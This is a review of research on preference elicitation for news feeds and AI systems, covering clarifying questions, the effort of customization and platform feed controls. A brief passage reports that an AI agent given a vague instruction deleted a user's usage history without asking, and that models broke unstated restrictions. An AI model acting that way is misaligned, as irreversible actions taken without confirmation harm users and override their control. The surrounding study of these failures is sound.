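GATE and OPEN both relied on the GPT-4 of 2023 and 2024 and are best read as early demonstrations. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the statistical approach further by adding data about other people's preferences. Its system, CAPE, first learns from many users' complete preference lists which preferences go together. For instance, someone who dislikes a conversational tone often wants formal definitions. CAPE then uses each answer to update its estimates of preferences it hasn't asked about.

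The task was to explain answers to questions about medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense in the way a particular user would like. Each method could ask five questions about 15 possible preferences, though a typical user held only two to four of them. In the table, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
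|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Language model trained by trial and error | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Using average preferences and asking nothing beat the prompted model by a wide margin and the trained model in three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions added only four to six points over using average preferences alone. Choosing the questions cleverly mattered even less, since CAPE needed only about one more question to do as well when it asked at random but still used what it had learned about other people.

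The prompted model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had seen no data about other users, so the table is weak evidence of what a stronger model would achieve. The users were also simulated and answered consistently. Real people may give noisier answers or change their minds, as Bose and colleagues acknowledge.

For feeds, the result suggests starting with a good default and using questions to find out where a reader differs from it. If nearly everyone who asks for unbiased news dislikes posts in capital letters, the system can leave those posts out without asking. The risk is that an unusual reader gets other people's preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) openly assumes in its mathematical model that the system knows exactly how preferences vary across the population, and notes that real systems may have only incomplete or biased data.

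### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a language model on conversations designed to reward good questions. This training requires knowing what the questions should uncover, so researchers usually start with a complete answer and hide parts of it.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 7B, to start with an empty profile of a film viewer and fill it in by asking questions. They began with full profiles, which a language model had written from viewers' ratings. They sorted the contents of each profile from general to specific and had a model write a question for each piece. Then they removed the pieces one at a time, most specific first, until the profile was empty. Each removal produced a training example that paired what remained of the profile with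 the question that would restore the piece just removed.

The researchers tested it on a simulated viewer who answered up to ten questions. They compared the reconstructed profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. The trained model tended to ask about genre and era first, then directors, then details such as humour and atmosphere.

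The model learned to ask questions in an order the researchers had chosen, which may not be the most useful one. Scoring by overlapping wording also gives a trivial detail as much weight as one that would change every recommendation. No real viewers took part.

Pranav M R and colleagues addressed some of these problems with a task in which people describe a picture for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 details from each. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered, which left it free to find its own order for the questions.

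When allowed one question for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, each recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to reproduce photographs, using the trained and untrained models in random order. Participants decided when to stop.

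| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model's questions led to better pictures in less time, although both the questions and the answers were longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. The longer questions may also have tired them, but the study didn't measure fatigue.

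Participants could look at the target photograph throughout, so they always had a correct answer to report, whereas our news reader has no such picture of the ideal feed. The method is meant to seek valuable information, but the training reward counted every hidden detail equally. Weighting the details by importance gave nearly the same results, although a language model supplied those weights, and they may not match what a particular person cares about.

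### Do models ask when they should?

A feed interview is designed to ask questions, but when a reader types a single sentence into a chatbot, the model must first decide whether to ask anything. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One was who played Annie, a role different actresses have had in different films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

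Newer models ask more often, but the rate varies by model and task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long computer tasks and gave models a simulated user to consult. The table shows how often three of the models asked, and how many tasks each solved in at least one of three attempts, without and with the option to ask.

| Model | Tool use: runs with a question | Tool use: tasks solved | Code repair: runs with a question | Code repair: tasks solved |
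|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions helped, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. But in tool use, GPT-5.2 asked many more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gained no more. Models also shouldn't aim to ask in every run, because the researchers deliberately included tasks where a model could work out the missing information by itself.

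Models also responded to what the researchers told them about how much a question would bother the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. With the busy executive, it made less progress on the tasks but gained more from each question, as the stopping rule predicts.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 on 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions had been made vague or removed. How often the models asked questions depended more on the software that ran them than on the choice of model. They asked in 27% of runs with one program and in about 10% with the other three.

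When the goal was missing, the models' success rate fell from 77% to 13%. Nobody replied to their questions, but Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success to 37%. When the restrictions were missing, the models finished the work as often as before but always broke an unstated rule. Answers would have raised success only from 0% to 3%, because the models rarely asked.

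When people describe the news feed they want, they tend to leave out what they want to exclude. A request that mentions no exclusions still looks complete, so a model that asks only when something seems unclear may never bring them up. A feed builder would do better to ask about exclusions every time.

Several other studies show that asking often and asking well are separate skills. *PrefDisco* (2025) found that 29% of attempts to personalise an answer, across 21 leading models, matched the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given the unclear instruction to "clear up" three things. It deleted a usage history without asking, then asked about the other two only because it couldn't find them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request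 or asked questions too vague to help. Its training method therefore rewards the decision to ask separately from the usefulness of the reply. *CLEAT* (2026) reports another trained system that asked about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly 84% of the time whether an instruction needed a question. Methods that asked at similar rates could differ considerably in how well they judged this.

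### When the reader doesn't fit the model

Better training won't help if the assumptions behind the questions are wrong. The statistical model assumes that the weights are fixed and that any inconsistency is random. But the casino gamblers' choices and prices conflicted in a predictable direction, and a reader's comparisons and slider settings could too. A system that only offers comparisons would get consistent answers and become more certain of the weights, with no evidence that sliders would have given different ones.

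Asking people repeated questions may also create the consistency that their answers seem to reveal. In the noise experiment, making real trade-offs helped people settle on preferences they hadn't had before. A system can't use expected information gain to tell whether it has discovered a reader's weights or helped to produce them, because uncertainty falls in both cases.

The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probabilities by the chance of each answer, which gives the same result in any order, so the model can't represent a reader who judges a post more leniently after seeing furious ones. Adaptive systems make this effect harder to notice because each reader gets a different sequence of questions. Two readers may end up with different weights because they want different things or because one of them saw the furious posts first.

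Designers could measure the effect of question order by giving two random groups the same questions in opposite orders. If a reader's answer changes when the system repeats an early question, the system should widen its range of possible weights, even though the usual update would narrow it.

A missing feature can do the most damage, because the system will attribute the reader's choices to the features it has. Suppose our reader dislikes alarming posts but doesn't mind opinion, and the system's list includes opinion but not alarm. The system starts by treating −2 and 0 as equally likely weights for opinion. It shows the reader an alarming opinion piece next to a calm report four times, and the reader picks the report each time. The system now assigns a 91% probability to the reader disliking opinion. It will remove calm columns the reader would have enjoyed and keep alarming reports. Its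 uncertainty about the weight has also fallen by more than half, so it is unlikely to ask about opinion again.

Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version of OPEN could look for new features when its uncertainty rises. In this example its uncertainty falls, so it would never start looking. Wrong predictions would be a better signal. The system could show a calm opinion piece that it expects the reader to reject. If the reader says, with surprise, "I'd read that," the system could ask an open-ended question about what made this post different from the other four.

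## What it costs people to say what they want

A system that stops asking questions when the next answer isn't worth the effort needs an estimate of how much effort each answer takes. In the example with three feeds, every question took the reader the same effort, but real questions vary widely. The reader could say in a second whether a headline frightened them, but might need several minutes to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a lighter tone.

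### Five kinds of work

To specify a feed, readers first have to recall the criteria that matter to them, and the MBA students recalled theirs very incompletely. They then have to find words for each criterion, or a control that represents it. If the control is a slider or a weight, they have to decide how high to set it. When two wishes conflict, they have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Finally, they have to check whether the system applied their criteria as they intended, usually by reading the resulting feed.

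Interfaces often shift this work from one kind to another. With a plain-language box, readers don't have to search for the right control, but they have to come up with the words. With sliders, they are given the words but have to choose amounts. Sample posts help readers think of criteria, but a post that is accurate and gloomy forces them to make a trade-off. When a system infers everything from a few taps, readers do very little at first but then have to work out what it inferred. A designer who measures only one kind of work may therefore think an interface is easier when it has only replaced that work with another kind.

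### Time, giving up and the workload questionnaire

Time is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether people found the work absorbing or irritating. The participant who spent longer on the full version of PILOT but found it less work told Goyal and colleagues, "It's effort that I like". Popowski and colleagues suggest that an interview about a feed may itself be a pleasant way to reflect.

In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products*, Franke and Schreier (2010) had 186 people design scarves with an online tool and then bid for them. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so nobody gained by bidding less than the scarf was worth to them. People bid more if they had enjoyed designing the scarf. Effort made a scarf more valuable to people who expected it to suit them, and less valuable to people who didn't.

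Companies also count how many people give up. Valenzuela, Dhar and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *Contingent Consumer Response to Self-Customization Procedures*, cite an estimate that 53% of people who put items in an online shopping cart leave without buying anything. Some probably found the choice too hard, but others may have disliked the price or only been looking. The count also misses people who saw the settings and never started. Some of Bonsai's users stopped editing their feeds because they were content and others because they had given up, and a log of their edits could look much the same.

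Researchers often measure how work felt with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. *Just Like This* (2026) describes an experiment on controlling graphics in which people rate each item from 0 to 100, with higher numbers always meaning a heavier load. The overall score is the plain average of the six ratings. In the original procedure, people also make 15 pairwise comparisons to show which items matter most.

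Two interfaces can have the same average score for different reasons. If an interview and a set of buttons both score 40, the interview's score might come from high mental demand and effort, and the buttons' score from frustration and a sense of having failed. A designer would need to fix different things in each case.

The questionnaire also has no item about finding words, so *Just Like This* adds a separate one on how hard it is to put an intention into words. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (Joshi and Yeh, 2026), a study of people writing together, shortened the questionnaire to mental demand, effort and frustration, because earlier work suggested the other items weren't relevant to that kind of task. That shorter version would have missed a difference in the feed interview experiment, where the interview felt less rushed than writing alone but was no more mentally demanding. Participants in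 that experiment also answered before seeing their feeds, so their scores don't include the work of checking them.

A single questionnaire at the end can't show when the work was hardest. *Value Development During the Customization Process* (2019) used software to estimate people's mood from their faces as they customized products online. Estimated mood fell at first and rose later. The researchers attribute the fall to the work of learning the tool and one's own preferences, and the rise to the pleasure of mastering both. People also frown when they concentrate, so some of the fall may reflect concentration instead of worse mood. But if people setting up feeds follow the same pattern, those who quit early will leave when their mood is lowest, and a final questionnaire will reach only those who continued.

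### How the number of judgments grows

Suppose our reader wants to put 20 posts in order. Comparing every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 judgments. Many of these are unnecessary if the reader is consistent, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. But 20 posts have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, and no single comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Because 61 answers can distinguish only 2⁶¹, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, orders, putting all the posts in order takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case.

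| Posts | Comparing every pair | Minimum for a full order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 20 | 190 | 62 |
| 40 | 780 | 160 |

Comparing every pair of 20 posts takes 190 comparisons, which would take over half an hour at ten seconds each. A sorting method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 62, which would take about ten minutes, but it assumes that every answer is right. People are less reliable when two posts are close. Asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer would bring the total up to 186, almost as many as comparing every pair.

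Even a perfect ranking of those 20 posts wouldn't cover the new ones in tomorrow's feed, so systems such as OPEN learn weights for features. Ten yes-or-no features can describe 1,024 kinds of post, but if their effects add up, the system needs only ten weights. The effects may not add up, though. Someone who likes jokes and war reports may hate jokes about war, and allowing for every such pair of features would add another 45 weights.

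The number of possible mixes for a whole feed also grows quickly with the number of topics. There are 66 ways to divide ten slots among three topics and 3,003 ways to divide them among six, even ignoring the order of the posts.

A useful system therefore has to work with partial knowledge of what the reader wants. Finding only the best of 20 posts takes 19 comparisons, because each of the others has to lose once. Sorting the posts into "keep" and "discard" takes 20 judgments, although these may change depending on which posts appear nearby. If the feed has room for ten posts, the system doesn't need to know how the reader would rank the ten it leaves out. Mistakes near the cut-off also do little harm, since the tenth-best and eleventh-best posts are probably almost equally good. Wrongly concluding that the reader wants no opinion pieces would do much more harm, so asking about that is a better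 use of the reader's time.

### One feature at a time or whole options

The format of a question can change how hard it feels even when the options stay the same. In *Variety for Sale* (1998), Cynthia Huffman and Barbara Kahn studied this problem for shops that offer so many variations that they may confuse customers. They compared presenting products one feature at a time with presenting them as whole options. People were more satisfied and learned more when they saw the information by feature.

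They were also more satisfied, and found the choice less complex, when they had to state what they preferred within each feature. Tasks that took more or less effort than this worked less well, so the easiest task is not always the best. Our reader may get more from saying which tone they prefer than from just reading a list of tones.

Valenzuela and colleagues compared the two formats in a series of experiments. In the first, 86 students imagined spending a semester in Australia and designed a travel insurance policy. The policy had three features, such as maximum coverage, and each feature had three levels, so there were 27 possible policies. Some students chose the level of each feature separately, and the others picked from a list of all 27.

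The format changed which policies students chose. Among those who chose by feature, 40.5% ended up with the middle level for at least two of the three features, compared with 18.4% of those who chose from the list and 26% expected from random picks. Valenzuela and colleagues argue that the middle level seems like a reasonable compromise when people look at one feature and its price, but that when they face 27 complete policies, it's easier to pick the one that is best on whatever matters most to them. The pattern was similar, though weaker, when 48 students in Hong Kong spent real money on pens.

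A reader who sets separate sliders for accuracy, humour and local news may leave each near the middle, but the same reader might pick a very serious feed when choosing among samples. Neither result shows which feed they would enjoy more.

In another experiment, 89 students customized an imaginary laptop. On scales from 1 to 7, those who chose feature by feature found it less difficult than those who chose among 27 complete laptops (2.83 against 3.97) and were more satisfied with the result (5.02 against 4.33). They also seemed more willing to buy the laptop, though that difference could have been chance. Three short lists may be easier to read than 27 complete laptops. Another possible explanation is that people who choose by feature don't have to notice what they are giving up.

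To separate the two, Valenzuela and colleagues had 84 students customize a DVD player that always cost $120, so a better picture meant worse sound or a less respected brand. Two groups chose by feature. The screen hid options that were no longer possible from one group and showed them crossed out to the other.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | By feature, lost options hidden | By feature, lost options crossed out | Whole products |
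|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 2.96 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Satisfaction with the choice | 5.81 | 4.28 | 4.31 |
| Willingness to buy | 5.38 | 3.86 | 3.66 |

Crossing out the options that each choice ruled out removed nearly all the advantage of choosing by feature. Much of the ease seems to have come from not seeing the trade-offs. Payne and colleagues want people to face trade-offs when they design something they will live with, but this may take away that ease. A feed interview that collects wishes one by one may feel easy because the reader hasn't yet discovered that few posts are calm, local, well-sourced and funny all at once.

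The ratings don't show which approach is better, because the students never used the DVD player. People who saw what they were losing might have been less disappointed later. For a feed, it probably makes sense to collect wishes one feature at a time, then show the reader only the few conflicts that would change many posts.

### Asking what a thing is for

Some questions are hard to answer because they require technical knowledge. Few people, for example, could specify a perfume by its ingredients. *Principles for User Design of Customized Products* (Taylor Randall, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich, 2005) describes a perfume company that works from a profile of the customer instead, and Dell's website, where customers configure the parts of a laptop.

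The same researchers compared two kinds of system for customizing laptops in *Research Note—User Design of Customized Products* (Randall, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2007). In a parameter-based system, people set the technical values themselves. In a needs-based system, they say how important each of their needs is, and a program works out which combination of parts should serve them best. With the parameter-based system, people who knew more about computers got better results. Novices got better results with the needs-based system.

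PILOT's recency setting shows how needs-based questions could apply to feeds. Hardly anyone could choose between 0.5 and 1.8 for the number that controls how quickly posts sink, but most people can say whether they want today's news or good articles from any time. A needs-based question spares people from judging amounts but makes the result harder to check. If the program responds to "I want to stay informed" by filling the feed with breaking news, a reader who never saw the number may not know what to change. The program could help by showing the setting it chose next to the reader's answer and letting experts edit it.

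### Does choosing wear people out?

People may answer the later questions in a long questionnaire carelessly. Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010), in *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, ran three field experiments with customers configuring tailor-made suits or cars. Some customers started with the features that had the most options and ended with those that had the fewest, while others did the reverse. The order affected how likely customers were to accept the firm's suggested option, which changed the design of the suits and both the design and price of the cars.

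The researchers attribute this to fatigue in a 2008 conference paper of the same title. Judging options uses up a limited mental resource, and people use too much of it early because they treat each decision almost as if it were the last. Someone who has just compared dozens of options will accept a default even for an easy decision. Someone who starts with the short lists should have more energy left for the long ones. The researchers point out that a firm could use this to earn more from its customers.

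The idea of a limited resource came from research on self-control, where later findings have cast doubt on it. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, the first major review combined 198 comparisons and found a medium-sized effect. A reanalysis then found that journals had mostly published the positive results, and correcting for this eliminated the effect. A joint study by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants also failed to reproduce it.

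Defenders of the ego-depletion effect blame the task used in the replication. Dang (2016) points out in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that participants in the original experiment got used to crossing out every letter "e" before they had to resist the habit, and that the 23 laboratories left out this first step. Englert and Bertrams (2021) contend in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that a later multi-laboratory test doesn't settle the matter either way.

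Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested a prediction much closer to the one about cars. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. If fatigue makes people simplify, tired nurses should give their own most common rating more often. They compared morning-shift nurses with afternoon-shift nurses while the shifts overlapped, and calls before breaks with calls after them. They set their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

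Other studies do report decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including one that analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate when they issued many in a day. Andersson and colleagues reply that most such studies searched existing data for patterns without fixing the analysis beforehand, and that almost any pattern can be explained as fatigue afterwards. Their own result also has limits, since a nurse's habitual rating comes from long experience, whereas a car buyer may accept the default because they know nothing about gearboxes.

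The order effect on suits and cars doesn't depend on this dispute, because the researchers controlled the order themselves, but it may have a cause other than fatigue. Wilcox and Song (2011), in *Discrepant Fluency in Self-Customization*, found that people use early decisions to form expectations about how hard later ones will be. When a later decision is harder or easier than they expected, they may spend more or less on it. For example, a person who goes from a long list to a short one is surprised by how easy the decision is, and that surprise can affect what they choose.

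Researchers could separate the explanations by giving some people a rest halfway through and telling others how many options are coming next. The rest should help if the cause is fatigue, and the warning should help if it is surprise. For now, a designer can randomize the order of questions in a feed interview. If people accept more defaults at the end no matter which questions come last, the interview is probably too long.

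### Who gains from a detailed specification

Some people benefit more than others from even an easy interview. Franke, Keinz and Steger (2009), in *Testing the Value of Customization*, found that people valued products tailored to their stated preferences more than standard ones. The gain was larger for people who understood their preferences better, could express them more clearly, and cared more about the product. The people who most need help saying what they want therefore gain least from a system that accepts their first answer without question.

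People can know a subject well without knowing their own preferences, or know their preferences without knowing the subject. A retired editor may know a great deal about journalism but not what they want to read in the evening, so they need real posts to react to. Another reader may never have thought about sourcing but know very well that alarming posts spoil their morning. That reader needs someone to turn a clear wish into a rule. A designer who tests for expertise would learn only how well each person knows the subject.

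In 2011, Bart Knijnenburg, Niels Reijmer and Martijn Willemsen compared five ways of using a system that recommended energy-saving measures for the home, and found that the best one depends on the user. Most people, especially experts, were most satisfied with a hybrid that combined what they said with what the system inferred from their behaviour. Novices and people who always try to find the best option seemed better off with an unpersonalized list of the most popular measures.

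*Effective user interface designs to increase energy-efficient behavior* reports that matching the method to people's knowledge can increase the energy they save. The paper's systems need less input from people because they arrange 79 energy-saving measures on a single scale of difficulty. If the scale fitted everyone perfectly, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find a person's place on it. Feeds have no such scale, because a reader who wants serious news may or may not also want jokes.

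The result for novices may not apply to social networks. A popular energy-saving measure is likely to suit most homes, but the most popular posts may include the angry ones that participants in the Twitter audit said they didn't want. A good starting feed for novices therefore can't simply be a list of what other people clicked on.

### When a ready-made feed is the better bargain

People's willingness to do this work depends on what the feed is for. Five of the ten participants in the second PILOT study said curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. One said they would "just close my tab and open Reddit" if curating felt like work. Another said they would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food. Four said they would accept a worse feed that took less effort.

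These trade-offs are sensible. If 15 minutes of questions spared our reader two minutes of unwanted posts a day, the interview would make up for the time it took within eight days. For a feed about a week's holiday, where it saved only one minute a day, it never would. The gains may also be small. In the feed interview experiment, the interview gave people roughly one more post they liked in every twenty, which matters to a daily reader but hardly at all to someone who visits once a month.

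A default is therefore the better choice when people want much the same thing, mistakes are easy to notice and undo, or the reader won't use the feed for long. CAPE's results support this, since average preferences accounted for most of the performance and the questions added only a little. Questions are more useful when the reader's tastes are unusual or a mistake would be hard to notice. If the default removes all opinion pieces, for example, the reader may never learn that they are missing.

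It also matters who chose the default. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes a railway that began adding a seat reservation, for one or two euros, unless customers unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%, and the railway earned another $40 million a year. Some passengers were probably glad of the seat, but we can't tell from the sales figures how many. A platform that sells advertising could gain in the same way from a default that keeps people scrolling.

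Readers can also start from a ready-made feed and correct it. Because they can object to what they see, they avoid most of the work of recalling what they want and much of the work of putting it into words. But they have more to check, and Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people may become attached to a first draft. Offering three clearly different feeds, each with a sentence about what it leaves out, would reduce that risk, though readers would have to make two comparisons. The system could then ask about the one exclusion that affects the most posts. It shouldn't save the other settings as stated preferences if the reader leaves them alone, because the reader may not have noticed them.

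## Keeping stated preferences up to date

A feed that suits our reader in March may suit them badly by June, even if they chose every setting with care.

### Why a good description goes stale

Stated preferences can become outdated when people's interests change. Barua and colleagues studied Compass, a system that asks people about their feed while they are watching it. Participants mostly wrote preferences in reaction to something they had just seen or to events in their lives, with titles such as "Champions League" and "New York Restaurants". A football fan may no longer need the "Champions League" preference after the final.

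A feed can also drift away from what a person wants, even when that hasn't changed, because the ranking keeps learning from their behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists signals such as how many reels a person viewed over 12 hours and how long they spent on an author over the past 84 days. Meta also predicts how likely a person is to tap "Interested", based partly on what they have reshared.

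Suppose a platform counts a written request as 50 taps, and every signal loses half its weight each week. A reader asks for calm news but taps ten alarming headlines a day. Within four days the taps outweigh the request, and after a week they count for about twice as much (53 against 25). The numbers are invented, but a ranking that lets requests lose weight over time as taps do will have this problem unless the user keeps repeating the request.

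People also forget that their settings exist. One participant in the Compass study, whose version had no reminders, forgot about the whole system and described it as "out of sight, out of mind".

If a reader starts opening alarming stories, they may want to follow a crisis closely for a while, or they may be giving in to headlines they would rather not see. A platform can't tell which from clicks alone. In the first case the platform should update the reader's stated preferences, and in the second it should keep following them. The simplest way to find out is to ask, preferably while the reader still remembers the stories.

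### Asking while people watch

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. To create a preference, the user types a title, such as "scientific fun facts", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model then writes a rubric, a list of the kinds of video the preference should cover.

YouTube loads a queue of videos in advance, so Compass has time to check each one before it appears. Compass collects the video's title, description and other details, along with three still images, and has a model summarise them. It then converts the summary and the user's preference into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The video counts as a match if the similarity is well above the cut-off, but if it is close to the cut-off, Compass asks the user.

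In the researchers' example, a woman who wants scientific facts comes across a video about human culture, and Compass asks whether she wants more like it. If she says yes, Compass adds facts about human culture to the rubric. She didn't have to foresee the question when she wrote her preference.

Compass also looks for preferences that the user hasn't stated. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. Occasionally, it summarises what she has been watching and how each preference has changed her feed. These summaries might remind her of an old preference or show her that she also enjoys history.

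Compass can't change YouTube's ranking directly, so it steers recommendations by imitating a viewer. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes some of them. If this has too little effect, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

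The researchers chose the 6% figure after pilot tests. In effect, it sets a minimum share for every topic, however much or little the user cares about it. One participant expected their preferences to appear in equal amounts and was disappointed that they didn't.

### What fifteen people can show

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven. Over ten days, participants completed up to five half-hour sessions on their own computers. The simpler version let people manage their preferences on a separate page and filtered out unwanted videos. It also steered the feed once when someone created a "See More" preference, but after that they had to press a button to steer it again.

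| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Rounds of background steering | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The differences in unwanted videos and usability could be chance. The other differences are probably too large to be chance, even with 15 people, but a study this small gives only a rough idea of their true size. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and nearly all were aged 18 to 24.

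The clearest result is that people with the simpler version almost never refined their preferences. They created about as many as the Compass group, roughly ten each, so they were just as willing to say what they wanted. But the whole group made only one refinement, pausing or resuming a preference, while the Compass group made 92. Of those, 76 were marking a video as a good or bad example, and only ten were text edits. People seem much more willing to answer a question about the video in front of them than to revise a description.

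The study can't show that these refinements improved the feeds, because Compass not only prompted people but also kept steering the feed without being told to, and the simpler version did neither. The timing suggests that the steering was a large part of why Compass feeds matched people's preferences. They matched well from the first session and didn't improve after that, even as refinements accumulated. Compass also inserted 107 videos directly, which presumably counted as matches if people watched them.

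The researchers' measure of a match also left out most of the refinements. To treat both groups alike, they used a classifier that was given the title of each preference but none of the examples people had marked. If someone had taught Compass that "fun facts" included human culture, the classifier might not have counted a video about it as a match. In a separate test on 408 preference-video pairs that participants had labelled, this method scored a matching video higher than a non-matching one about 84% of the time. The 49.3% therefore estimates how many videos fitted the titles people had written, not how many they were glad to have watched.

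Testing two more versions of Compass would separate the effects of asking questions and steering automatically. One would ask questions but leave the steering to the user, and the other would steer automatically without asking any. Participants could also rate a random sample of videos from their feeds a few days later. If automatic steering alone did as well as the full system, Compass could skip the questions for most people.

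The study found less evidence of drift than its premise suggests. In the group with the simpler version, feeds moved *towards* people's "See More" preferences by about six percentage points per session. This may be because people kept adding preferences, and each new "See More" preference triggered a round of steering. Ten days may also be too short for drift to show. The study gives stronger support to the point about forgetting. People in this group pressed the button to steer their feeds fewer than two times each, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well.

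It's also unclear how carefully users had thought about their preferences. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but their higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent could be due to chance. They mostly asked for topics and seldom for a slower pace, more variety or less compulsive viewing, probably because a prompt about one video makes people think about what that video shows. A preference that someone accepts just after disliking a clip may also reflect momentary irritation. Compass could check this by asking users again a week later.

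### Controls that platforms have released

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool called Your Algorithm. Instagram began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, according to Social Media Today. The tool launched in the United States that December, then reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed on June 10. It is now available worldwide in English.

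The tool shows an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram predicts a person cares about. People can add topics or type what they want to see more or less of, and each change applies to all three parts of the app. When Instagram recommends a post because of one of these topics, it adds a label such as "From Running", which people can tap to change the preference. Like PILOT's labels, these let people correct a rule as soon as they notice its effect.

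Our reader could ask for more economics, but not for more posts from the reporters they already follow, as Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. Instagram has a separate "Following" feed, so the reader can either see only the accounts they follow or let Instagram decide how often those accounts appear. When Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, showed new designs that would let people open the tool by swiping inside the feed, the most popular comments were requests to see the people the commenters followed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

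Threads, Meta's text-based network, has tools for temporary wishes.

| Control | Launch | How people ask | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo | February 2026 | Public post | Three days |
| Your Algo | June 2026 | Private request | One, three or seven days |

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that people can write a post beginning "Dear Algo" to say what they want more or less of in their Threads feed. Meta's examples are a live basketball game and a television series that someone hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. The tool launched in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

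Threads rejects some requests, including those for topics with too little content, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Posts that appear because of a request are labeled as such.

The public format can discourage people from making sensitive requests. The Bonsai user who felt guilty about wanting fewer posts on a political conflict would be very unlikely to ask for that publicly. Your Algo avoids this problem by keeping requests private, and it lets people choose how long each one lasts, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

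Expiry dates work well for requests about an election or a cup final, but poorly for lasting preferences. A reader who never wants posts in capital letters would have to repeat the request 52 times a year at the longest setting, and about 122 times with Dear Algo. A better design might keep such dislikes until the user removes them and set end dates only for requests tied to an event. When a request expired, the system could offer to renew it with one tap.

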